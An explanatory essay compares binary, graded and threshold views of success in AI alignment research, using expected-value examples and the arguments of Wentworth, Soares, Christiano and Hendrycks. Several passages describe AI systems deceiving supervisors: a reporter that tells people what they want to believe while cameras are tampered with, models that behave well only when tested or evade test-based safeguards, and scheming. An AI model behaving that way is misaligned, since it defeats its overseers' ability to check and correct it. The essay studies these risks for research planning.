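# Binary, graded and threshold views of success in AI alignment research

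## What counts as success for an alignment research agenda

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers or users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from companies, governments, universities and civil society contributed, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. Its glossary notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour, and that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent. Much of the concern behind the field is about loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

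Anyone who funds alignment research or plans a career in it has to compare research agendas, and the comparison depends on how much partial success is worth. On the binary view, an agenda either solves its problem or contributes nothing. On the graded view, partial progress counts in proportion to its size. On the threshold view, progress counts only once the resulting system passes a set level of reliability, which may be well below perfection. Even with the same forecasts, an agenda's estimated value can differ by a factor of five depending on which view is used.

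### Agendas and their target problems

A research agenda is a programme of work aimed at one stated problem, though in practice its boundaries are unclear. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, covers about 70 agendas. Its *Methodology* page describes an agenda as an abstraction that spans many papers and organisations, linked by similar methods, similar aims or just the same circle of people. Some agendas are tightly organised, such as the Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic, which tries to explain the inner mechanisms of neural networks. Others, such as "iterative alignment" (roughly, training out each model's faults as they appear), are very large and have no leader.

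The review sorts agendas by target problem, the problem each one sets out to solve, using a list of thirteen drawn up by the researcher David Dalrymple. It links 29 agendas to the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations, and 26 to the problem that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than human experts at nearly every cognitive task, could fool its human supervisors. Only six bear on corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. The reviewers tagged each agenda with the problem it would affect "if it succeeded", a phrase that doesn't specify whether partial success counts.

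### Probability, expected value and marginal value

In AI alignment research, a probability of catastrophe is a person's judgement of how likely advanced AI is to lead to human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. These estimates often refer to different events. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports several. Dalrymple lowered his estimate for human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research has written that the world could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%, given political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

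The expected value of an uncertain project is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of cutting a risk by 5 percentage points is therefore worth 0.5 points in expectation. Marginal value is the change in expected outcome from one more unit of work, such as a researcher-year. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates marginal value by multiplying three factors: how good it would be to solve the problem, what fraction of the problem a doubling of resources would solve, and how few resources the problem already gets. Taken at face value, this formula is graded because it gives credit for solving part of a problem. Someone who holds the binary view has to read the fraction as a probability of solving the whole problem.

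Marginal value is also easy to confuse with average value. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected that the post divided the field's total chance of averting disaster by the number of people in the field. The commenter expected 500 researchers to have well over half the chance that 1,000 would have. If so, the next recruit adds less than the average member does. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* includes diminishing returns in a deliberately simple model, in which one extra career averts 49 microdooms, each a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe.

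### Research progress, reliability and outcome

"Progress on alignment" may mean how much of the research problem researchers have solved, how reliable the resulting AI system is, or how good the outcome is for the world.

*How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) guesses that research in the field is about 10–20% done. Reliability, by contrast, is a property of a particular system, the probability that it behaves as intended over a stated set of situations or a stated period. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and scored how consistent, robust and predictable they were, with a separate score for how much harm their failures did. It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which shows that reliability needs its own measurements. The study leaves out adversarial attacks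 and value alignment, which alignment researchers also care about.

AI systems can be fairly reliable now while alignment remains an open research problem. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, takes this view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), where he considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". His colleague Jan Leike takes a similar position in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Leike reports that one class of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's models from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. He also says that today's methods rely on people being able to read and understand what the models produce, which will stop being true of much more capable systems. Both men are judging their own employer's products, and Leike calls the automated audits behind his broader assessment very imperfect. Deployed systems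 can also lag behind the research. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with methods that already exist.

The outcome of deploying an AI system depends on more than how well the system behaves. A superintelligence that reliably does what a dictator intends would lead to a terrible outcome, while a badly behaved system may do little harm if its environment is secure enough. Whether a partly aligned AI gives a partly good outcome is therefore a separate question from whether a partial research result is useful.

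### Three success curves

A success curve is the function that turns research progress into a reduction of risk. Let *x* be the fraction of the target problem that researchers have solved, from 0 to 1, and let *D* be the reduction in risk that success would bring. The three views then look like this:

- Binary: the reduction is *D* if *x* = 1, and zero for anything less.
- Graded: the reduction is *D* × *x*, a straight line.
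- Threshold: the reduction is *D* if *r*(*x*) ≥ *r*\*, and zero otherwise. Here *r*(*x*) is the reliability of a system built with that much progress and *r*\* is the level it has to reach.

Progress on clearing a heap of rubbish from a back garden, the example in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, rises in a straight line with spending, because each payment removes about the same amount. Progress on a famous open question in mathematics is closer to the binary curve. *How hard a problem is alignment* uses the example of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly. If alignment similarly depends on one or two abstract advances that few people are working on, much of the effort so far may have been wasted. *How hard a problem is alignment* considers this a little implausible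 and expects something more like air or nuclear safety, where engineers add layers of precautions until the system is safe enough. On that view, progress is graded, and success comes when it reaches the "safe enough" threshold.

The binary and threshold curves are both steps, but on different quantities, so the second is not a relaxed version of the first. The binary step comes at the far end of research progress, and the nature of the problem fixes that point. The threshold step is on a system's reliability, and people choose where to put it based on how much failure they can tolerate. Safety engineers do this routinely. Rabanser and colleagues cite two examples, both of which allow some failure: a standard for safety equipment whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁵, and a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Transformer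 reports the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that AI companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to levels that society accepts from sources such as nuclear reactors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sets the same type of criterion for a programme in which AI agents do the alignment research. The programme should end in a well-calibrated estimate that the next AI is unlikely to be scheming, that is, secretly working towards aims of its own.

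The threshold view allows three conclusions that make no sense on the binary view. An unfinished agenda can count as a full success, carrying on with it has no value once the system has passed the bar, and a finished agenda can be denied credit if some other unsolved problem keeps the system below *r*\*.

All three curves start at zero and never fall, but this is an assumption. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) argues that solving the problems that leaders and policymakers already understand may speed up the deployment of advanced AI, leaving less time for the problems they do not understand. If that is right, the success curves for some agendas dip below zero.

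### A worked example

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 20%, and full success of an agenda would cut it by 5 percentage points, to 15%. The agenda has a 10% chance of finishing, a 40% chance of getting halfway and a 50% chance of getting nowhere. The threshold view also depends on how much of the research is needed to make a system reliable enough, so the table has two columns for it, one assuming 40% is enough and the other assuming 80% is needed. All entries except the probabilities are percentage points of risk removed.

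| Result | Probability | Binary | Graded | Threshold at 40% | Threshold at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 10% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Halfway | 40% | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Nowhere | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

On the binary view, only the first row counts, so the expected value is 0.1 × 5, or 0.5. The graded view adds 0.4 × 2.5 for the halfway result, for a total of 1.5. On the threshold view, if 40% of the research is sufficient, halfway is worth as much as completion, and the expected value is 0.5 × 5, or 2.5. If 80% is needed, halfway is worth nothing and the expected value is the same as on the binary view, but only because the forecast contains no result between 80% and completion. The threshold view can therefore give the highest expected value of the three or tie for the lowest, and an evaluator who does not know the threshold has to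 average over the possibilities.

The choice of view also affects which research to fund. Suppose one grant moves 10 percentage points of probability from "nowhere" to "halfway", and another moves 10 points from "halfway" to "finished". On the binary view, the first grant is worth nothing and the second is worth 0.5 points. With a threshold at 40%, the first is worth 0.5 points and the second is worth nothing. On the graded view, each is worth 0.25 points.

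The binary, graded and threshold views agree about an agenda that either finishes or gets nowhere, as long as a finished agenda also clears the reliability bar. They can disagree about one that partly succeeds. Published estimates often include only complete success and failure. The median case in *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) assumes a 50% chance of a 5% reduction in risk and multiplies the two by about 500 billion expected years of life, which gives 12.5 billion years saved. Because the calculation includes only one size of success, a reader cannot tell how its author would value a partial success.

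### How high to set "solved"

Even the binary view requires a definition of a complete solution. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from two goals. "Safety" means avoiding a loss of control, and "Benefits" means gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. Failing to achieve Safety counts as failing on the alignment problem, achieving Safety without Benefits is a "costly non-failure", and achieving both is "victory".

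He then separates three ways of not failing. People avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent AI agents. They handle it if they build such agents and keep control, but cannot safely use the agents' main abilities, perhaps because they can trust the agents only with mathematics or only in very restrictive environments. They solve it if they build such agents, can safely use their main abilities, and achieve both Safety and Benefits. People who avoid or handle the problem could still achieve victory, since they might get the benefits by other means, such as narrower AI systems or enhanced human minds. A method for confining dangerous AI might therefore let people handle the problem without solving it, and whether the method counts as a success depends on which of those two goals its evaluator had in mind.

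Carlsmith also lists more exacting standards and explains why he does not require them:

- Safety at all scales: people can safely go on to build the most powerful agents that are possible at all. He thinks it unwise to plan for this now, when the first safe superintelligences could help with it. If they tried their hardest and found no way, humans would not have done better alone.
- Fully competitive safety: people can do this while keeping pace with even extremely incautious rivals, so that safety costs almost nothing extra. For him it is enough that the cost is low enough, given the actual competition, to avoid a loss of control.
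- Permanent safety: no loss of control ever happens afterwards. He regards this as an attempt to control the future too tightly.
- Complete alignment: the AI fully shares the values that people would endorse after unlimited reflection.

The case for complete alignment assumes that nobody will be able to contain or correct a superintelligence once it has long-term goals, that it will pursue those goals to the extreme, and that even slightly wrong goals pursued to the extreme lead to a future without value. Carlsmith takes none of this for granted. He thinks that limiting what the AI can do and building in rules such as "don't lie" are both likely to help, and that people should keep the ability to shut the system down. His own standard is modest enough that someone could meet it while a rogue AI built by somebody else is already at large, and he says that meeting it is not enough on its own.

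*Alignment is not solved* sets an even lower immediate bar. Leike argues that researchers only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, then hand over the rest of the work, including aligning a superintelligence. He reasons that if humans could find the solution, a system at their level could too.

Changing the definition of success affects each view differently. On the binary view, an agenda that delivers only a trustworthy AI researcher succeeds by Leike's standard and fails by the standard of complete alignment. On the graded view, it gets full credit by the first standard and partial credit by the second. The threshold view is less sensitive to the definition because it requires the same level of reliability under both. Some disputes between the views are therefore partly about definitions. Someone who says that only a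 full solution counts, and means a solution in Carlsmith's sense, may value the same agendas as someone who accepts a "good enough" solution but judges it against complete alignment.

Some people doubt that alignment research has an end point. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares hoping to solve alignment to hoping that a single paper will solve geopolitical stability. People maintain stability, and a level of reliability can be maintained in the same way. The threshold view is therefore compatible with this comparison, while the binary view is compatible only if its holders name a stopping point such as Carlsmith's.

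## The view that only a complete solution counts

A seal on a pressurised joint either holds or fails. A gasket that closes 95% of the gap does not keep in 95% of the gas, since gas escapes through the remaining opening. On space shuttle flights before Challenger broke apart in 1986, hot gas had partly eroded the rubber O-rings in the booster joints. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in tests, and NASA managers concluded that they had a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage was a sign that something was wrong and could not be used to infer safety.

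People who hold the binary view think that alignment is similar. They argue that if an AI is far more capable than its supervisors and wants something they do not, it will look for the gaps they left, so closing most of them achieves little. The comparison is imperfect even for seals, because a boat with a slow leak stays afloat as long as the pump keeps up. It also concerns a finished product, while the binary view is about research. People who hold that view have to explain why work that falls short of a solution would be worth nothing to the researchers who build on it.

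### Side problems and the bottleneck

The alignment researcher John Wentworth offered such an explanation in a 2025 story. Seven friends are planning a drive from San Francisco to a hotel in Los Angeles, in the days before online maps. Alice works on the bottleneck, choosing the main route, and eventually settles on the I-5, an inland highway. While she is thinking, the others try to help.

Four of them waste their time. One plots a route from Monterey to San Luis Obispo, an area the I-5 avoids. Another starts from the car park and works south, but the fastest route starts by going east. A third works backwards from the hotel. The fourth finds a petrol station in Paso Robles, which is too far from the I-5 to be worth the detour. The other two contribute. One buys snacks, which are welcome on any route. The other notices that there are only two easy passes through the mountains north of Los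 Angeles, one on the I-5 and one near the coast, and works out how to reach the hotel from each.

Wentworth concludes that side problems have a hidden requirement, which is that their solutions must work with whatever the central solution turns out to be. A solution to the bottleneck is acceptable even if it makes the other subproblems harder, because new solutions to those are easier to find than another solution to the bottleneck. If a solution to a side problem does not work with the central one, he writes, the contribution most likely "will not be small; it will be completely worthless". He clarifies in a footnote that the research field he has in mind is AI alignment.

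Let *q* be the probability that someone solves the bottleneck, *p* the probability that a given side result fits that solution, and *v* the value of the result if it fits. The expected value of the result is then *q* × *p* × *v*. If *q* is 30% and *p* is 5%, this is 1.5% of *v*. If *p* is instead 90%, which is roughly the position of the friend who bought snacks, it is 27% of *v*. Side work can therefore still be valuable under Wentworth's argument if *p* is high enough, but he thinks *p* is tiny for much of the work that people in the field do.

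Some commenters on the story disagreed about *p*. One said that a planner who gives the I-5 a 65% chance can reasonably prepare for the I-5. Someone replied that this is fine for anyone who knows enough to narrow down the options, but that the difficult case is a huge, unmapped space of possible routes. Another commenter would want a 20% chance of a fit before spending time on a side problem, but thought 1% would be enough for someone who sees the field as many small problems. A further comment compared research to testing which roads connect, where even finding a dead end is not wasted work.

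A different objection is stronger because it applies even when *p* is zero. One commenter noted that nobody knows how long Alice will need, and suggested adding two more friends. The "Time Buyer" finds solutions that will fail on the hardest version of the problem but delay disaster until Alice has finished. The "Trip Canceler" persuades everyone to stay at home, or at least to leave later. Neither friend's work has to become part of the final route to be valuable. The formula omits this value, which could be a large part of the total if a deadline is what makes alignment dangerous.

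### Do the components multiply?

In reply, Greenblatt questioned whether alignment has a bottleneck. He argued that in many fields, most of the work consists of slightly improving small components, which are mostly independent and whose effects multiply. His examples include medicine, education, mechanical engineering, computer chess and current work on AI capabilities. Wentworth answered that these fields, or at least deep learning today, have already solved their big central problems, so only small improvements remain.

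Both positions are consistent with a model in which a system's performance is the product of several factors. With ten factors, improving each by 10% multiplies performance by about 2.6, and each improvement helps. But if one factor is zero, performance stays at zero however much the other nine improve. Greenblatt and Wentworth can therefore agree that the factors multiply and still disagree about whether one of them is zero in alignment.

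Wentworth considers it obvious that AI safety will need a new paradigm before superintelligence, and he expects little of today's work on smaller problems to survive the change. Greenblatt does not find this obvious. He grants that paradigm shifts have invalidated earlier work in every field on his list, but he doubts that one has to happen before AI systems can replace human researchers. This disagreement leads to the question of when people could safely hand the research over to AI.

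Wentworth's answer gives little guidance about a field that is still in progress. If every field that advances in small steps counts as one that has solved its central problem, nobody can identify such a field until afterwards. A mechanical engineer who joined the discussion gave a more useful test, based on how well the requirements are known. When engineers develop something new, such as a surgical robot, the bottleneck is usually working out the requirements, and if those are wrong, even the best design is wrong. In standardised areas such as aerospace, engineers know the requirements much better, and many small things matter. Alignment looks more like the surgical robot by that test, given how much researchers disagree about what a solution would have to do.

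The same engineer added that robotics as a whole has had a series of bottlenecks: once gearboxes, later perhaps motors and processors, and now mostly machine vision and batteries. The earlier ones stopped being bottlenecks when they became good enough, though engineers kept making minor improvements. A bottleneck is therefore not enough to justify the binary view, because work on the bottleneck may progress by degrees.

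### Plans that miss the hard part

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a related criticism in 2022. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities start to carry over to many new areas but its alignment does not. Many of the safety properties that developers had trained into it would then break. He calls preventing this the hard part, and he reviewed more than a dozen research plans to see whether each one addresses it. He wrote most of his replies as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of them.

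One imagined researcher proposes training AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they are planning to deceive anyone. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system directed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond. Anyone who starts from a truthful AI is therefore assuming that the hard part of the problem has already been solved.

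Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman were building image classifiers that notice when a picture is ambiguous and ask a person how to label it, and they hoped to extend the method to more powerful systems. In an exchange with them, Nate Soares called this a simple tool worth having, but he could not see how it would help to direct a system after the sharp left turn. His colleague Rob Bensinger compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. Armstrong thought that theory had gone as far as it could for now and that only practical experiments would produce the next insights.

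Soares judges a plan by what it aims at, although he is often read as holding the binary view. Wentworth's agenda at the time, which looked for a common format that any intelligent system would use for its concepts, passes this test because it would solve a large part of the problem if it worked, though Soares does not expect it to. He also endorses interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, and says that better tools would help even if they fall far short of what the hard part requires. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky also gives small gains some credit, using a logistic curve.

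Soares worries about how effort is allocated, and he predicts "death by problem not assailed". If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated agendas, each aimed at the hard part, he would start to think the odds were favourable, even if he doubted every agenda. If each agenda had an independent 3% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 95%. Someone can therefore take a binary view of each agenda and still value every additional attempt. In practice, the true probability would be lower because researchers share assumptions, so the agendas' chances would not be independent.

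### The worst-case method

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group that works mainly on theory, built an all-or-nothing standard into the research process itself. Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) is about "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most proposals for avoiding it depend on facts about what neural networks will turn out to learn. He wants a training method that works however those facts turn out, and he searches for one as follows:

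1. Propose a training algorithm that might produce an aligned AI.
2. Look for a plausible story in which the algorithm leads to egregious misalignment, or makes the AI too costly or weak to compete with unaligned ones.
3. Add detail to the story, to see whether it contradicts itself or anything known about the world. If it does, drop the story.
4. If the story survives, repair the algorithm or discard it, and start again.
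5. If a precise algorithm survives every attempt to find such a story, build it and see how it works in practice.

The third step does remove some objections. Christiano imagined an AI that predicts events by simulating the world in terms of atoms. He noticed that the story was inconsistent, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of surroundings that include the computer itself. A more modest version, in which the AI reasons in concepts unfamiliar to people, remained plausible, and he went back to improving the algorithm.

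ARC's best-known use of the method is on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a model that predicts what cameras will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may "know" about the tampering, in the sense that its predictions depend on it, while the predicted footage looks normal.

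An obvious proposal is to add a "reporter", a component that answers questions about what the model knows, and to train it on scenes where people can check the answers. But the reporter may learn to say what a person watching the footage would believe. This gives the same answers as honest reporting on every scene that people can check correctly, so the training cannot distinguish the two. They differ when someone has tampered with a camera in a way that people cannot detect, which is when an honest answer is most needed. Researchers can then repair the proposal, for example by penalising one kind of reporter, and look for a case where the repair fails. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for new ideas, reported that every strategy considered by then had failed in at least one such case.

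One counterexample is enough because a worst-case guarantee must hold in every plausible situation. If each situation scores 1 when the model answers honestly and 0 when it does not, an algorithm that succeeds in 99 situations out of 100 has an average score of 0.99 but a minimum score of 0, and the guarantee depends on the minimum. The minimum also matters in practice. In Christiano's camera example, faked footage can look better than any future the AI could really bring about. An AI that searches for the plan with the best-looking footage will then tend to find the failing case, even if a randomly chosen plan would almost never lead to it.

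A counterexample shows that an algorithm isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would fail in practice. ARC said that the situations described in counterexamples may or may not come up with real systems. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, in which case only empirical work would matter.

ARC used the worst-case standard to decide whether an algorithm passes, but it still saw value in algorithms that fail. Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. If the search failed, he expected it to identify simple cases in which misalignment seems inevitable, which he called "a really great consolation prize". *Prizes for ELK proposals* also allowed a contest entry to win without solving the problem, as long as it handled all the known counterexamples and forced the judges to find a new one.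 ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, from 197 proposals, although most of the entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

Soares included ELK among the plans that miss the hard part. He worried that a system might gain new abilities by some route other than its original training, much as people gained most of their technology through culture rather than genes. Its concepts could then quickly become unreadable to the reporter. An ARC researcher replied that the group was already studying specific ways this could happen, such as a model that runs its own internal search or designs new ways of thinking, and had found real problems but none that would make the approach fail. He asked for a concrete example of a computation that would defeat the reporter. Another participant objected that stating the problem concretely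 may be the hard part, in which case a method that handles only concrete stories will miss it. That objection is difficult to dismiss, since the method can only find failures that someone can imagine.

### Where ARC's programme stands

ARC has since shifted its main focus away from ELK. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor recalled that ELK made sense philosophically but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the more concrete goal of estimating how often a model would behave catastrophically, and doing so better than by running it on random inputs.

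Random testing works badly for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and testers would need roughly 10¹⁸ random inputs to measure it. Someone who knew that the catastrophe required these three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

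ARC expects that a sufficiently good explanation of a network's structure always allows an estimate at least as accurate as random testing with the same amount of computing. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The estimate must follow from the structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, random testing suggests that it always outputs 1. If nothing in the structure pointed either way and the starting estimate was zero, ARC's kind of estimator would count only the 100 cases it had checked. The caution of the worst-case method still applies here, because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that anyone tries.

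By 2026 the group had results for the average case. A researcher at ARC, writing for himself, describes a method that beats random testing on a simple type of neural network, on average over possible settings of its weights. Trained networks are harder because their weights are far from random, and ARC's plan for them is still shaped by the worst case. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If training could produce weights scrambled like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms.

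Much of the rest is missing. The ARC researcher says the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to turn structure into a better estimate. The group has spent very little time on realistic inputs or on what the AI should be aligned to. The part closest to the camera problem, detecting when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold, and nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a theorist who had left the group after a little more than a year, explains why he became sceptical. He doubts, among other things, whether an explanation of limited size would reliably cover a model's scheming, which may contribute nothing to its measured performance. In a later comment on that piece, someone who had returned to ARC claims much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting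 ones.

ARC's current goal is also less absolute than Christiano's original goal. According to the ARC researcher, the plan is to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is "acceptably small", which is a threshold. ARC now demands completeness of the estimator, which has to stay accurate even when training has, in effect, taught the model to fool its evaluators.

### What the binary view has to assume

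The binary view holds only if the target problem contains an unsolved bottleneck that cannot be solved incrementally. Without such a bottleneck, improvements to the components multiply, as Greenblatt describes, and each has some value. Work outside the bottleneck must also be unlikely to fit the eventual solution. This is plausible when nobody can list the candidate solutions, but becomes less plausible as the field narrows them down.

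This view depends on partial results having no other use, such as buying time or guiding the next attempt. That is its hardest premise to defend, and neither Soares nor Christiano accepts it. The view also depends on one remaining gap being about as bad as many. This is a reasonable assumption about an AI that can find the gap and do irreversible damage through it, but a poor one about a weaker system whose mistakes people can notice and correct.

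## The view that every improvement counts

People who hold the graded view think that fixing some of an AI system's faults is worthwhile even if others remain. They expect the risk from AI to come from many sources, including flaws in training, tests that miss those flaws, companies that deploy too early and governments that react too late. A catastrophe may need several of these at once, so making any one of them less likely lowers the overall risk. Similarly, seat belts, better brakes and speed limits each prevent some road deaths, even though crashes still happen.

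### Ten small reductions

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 20%, and a safety measure stops one in ten of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The risk falls to 18%. A second measure that stops one in ten of the remainder lowers it to 16.2%. After ten such measures, the risk is 20% × 0.9¹⁰, or about 7%. Together, the measures remove almost two thirds of the risk, although no single one comes close to solving the problem.

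This result depends on the measures being independent, which is also how Greenblatt pictures most components of a research field. Independence here means that each measure is as good at stopping the catastrophes the others miss as it is at stopping catastrophes in general. The table shows what happens when the measures are not independent. In every row, one measure alone reduces the risk from 20% to 18%, and only the overlap between measures changes.

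| How the ten measures overlap | Risk after one | Risk after ten |
|---|---|---|
| Each stops a different tenth of the catastrophes | 18% | 0% |
| Independent | 18% | 7% |
| Half the risk is beyond the reach of all ten | 18% | 11% |
| All ten stop the same tenth | 18% | 18% |

The third row might describe an AI that recognises when people are testing it and can get past every safeguard that relies on tests. Each measure then removes 20% of what remains of the 10 percentage points of risk it can reduce, and none of the other 10. Ten measures leave a risk of 10 + 10 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and adding more of the same kind cannot bring it below 10%.

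Researchers who test each measure separately would get the same result in all four rows. Separate tests are therefore not enough to estimate what the measures achieve together, which also requires looking for causes that would defeat several at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists ways alignment techniques might fail and analyses which techniques each failure could affect. It treats correlations between failures as central to defence in depth, the practice of layering imperfect safeguards.

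A recent case gives some support to both the graded view and the worry about shared failures. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for the behaviour, which is what one would expect if risk has many sources. But the company's pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment. If a developer uses the same audits to judge many measures, a blind spot in the audits affects its judgment of all of them.

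### Pragmatic AI Safety

The AI researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave an early statement of the graded view in their 2022 series of posts, "Pragmatic AI Safety". They wanted researchers to ask whether a piece of work improves the current situation instead of whether it solves every problem. In the fifth post, *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022), they rated problems in alignment, robustness, monitoring and transparency by importance, neglectedness and tractability.

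Hendrycks and Woodside mainly criticised what they called asymptotic reasoning, in which people imagine an AI of unlimited ability and conclude that any imperfect safeguard will fail against it. They replied that defences can also use AI, so if both attackers and defenders become more capable, the outcome depends on the difference between them. They compared tax law, where clever people find loopholes in fixed rules, with criminal courts, where a judge or jury can apply a standard such as "reasonable" to a case that nobody foresaw. They also noted that information security professionals don't expect perfect protection and try to make attacks too costly to be worthwhile.

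Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged a limit to this reply. They did not expect anyone to restrain a system far more intelligent than all others, and concluded that people should avoid creating such a large gap in intelligence. This will not reassure someone who expects the gap anyway.

They also answered the objection that humanity has only one chance, so safety must be all or nothing. They said that extinction either happens or doesn't, but its probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and people can reduce it. This is true, but it doesn't establish the graded view, because the probability could barely change until researchers solve a bottleneck.

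Hendrycks and Woodside did not count every gain on a safety test as an improvement. Image classifiers that become more accurate also tend to become better at spotting unusual images, so a higher score for spotting them may only reflect general progress in AI. They wanted researchers to also measure how their work affects general capabilities, and to favour work that improves safety without speeding up the arrival of dangerous systems.

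### Counting in nines

The series also argued that going from 99.9% safe to 99.99% safe is highly valuable. Engineers often describe reliability by counting the nines in the percentage, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. The mathematician Terence Tao has proposed using the same unit for risks in general, because percentages are hard to judge without context. For example, 60% is a landslide share of the vote but a worrying chance of success for a medical operation.

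If *p* is the probability that nothing goes wrong, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − *p*). Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. The small difference between 99% and 99.9% grows when the risk is repeated. A civilisation with a 99% chance of surviving each year has a 37% chance of surviving a century. At 99.9% a year the chance is 90%, and at 99.99% it is 99%.

Nines also make independent measures easy to add up. A 20% risk of catastrophe corresponds to 0.7 nines of safety. Each measure that removes a tenth of the remaining risk adds about 0.046 nines, whether it comes first or last, so 22 of them add a full nine. In percentage points, the first measure removes 2 points of risk and the tenth only 0.8.

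### Cheap measures and partial adoption

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, made a case for partial progress in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. Part of his argument was that a safety measure lowers risk only if AI companies use it. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and said he is not a neutral party.

Karnofsky drew on his experience of funding work on farm animal welfare. Many advocates had been trying to turn people vegan or hoping for a legal ban on factory farming. Others asked companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, and many companies agreed quickly, because the change was cheap and a few protesters were bad publicity. He estimated that companies had kept perhaps half or more of these promises, and still called this the most successful programme Open Philanthropy had funded. The work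 required people to accept that the goal was to make the situation better, even if it would not be good.

Karnofsky thinks there are many similar measures for AI that would make systems much safer without making a company fall behind its competitors. Developing them takes research, since someone has to find versions cheap enough for competitors to copy. But he sees no way to get the risk down to a low level without government policy as well.

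Partial adoption of a safety measure can achieve much of the benefit of full adoption, even if one careless company can cause a catastrophe. Suppose five companies each have an independent 4% chance of causing one. The total risk is 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5%. If three of them adopt a measure that halves their own risk, the total falls to 13.3%, and if all five adopt it, to 9.6%. Adoption by 60% of the companies therefore gives about 59% of the benefit. This share is smaller when the initial risk is higher. If each company starts with a 50% chance, adoption by three gives only about 36% of the benefit, because at least one of the other two is likely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

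According to the interview's summary, Karnofsky also expects responsible companies to use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones. In that case, partial adoption would also protect people from the companies that refuse. This depends on the responsible companies having most of the resources and their AIs being trustworthy.

### An experiment on ten alignment failures

Some of the best evidence that researchers can reduce alignment failures one at a time comes from studies in which AI agents do the research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that made models less prone to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) followed in August and applied the idea to ten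 failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and hallucination. This second study came from Anthropic and its fellows programme, and its agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8.

For each failure, a team of five agents tried to improve a small open-weight model with between 2 and 7 billion parameters. The agents started from a survey of the literature. They then repeated the following steps for up to 48 hours, or until progress stopped:

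1. An agent proposes a training method and writes it up as a short paper, before seeing any result.
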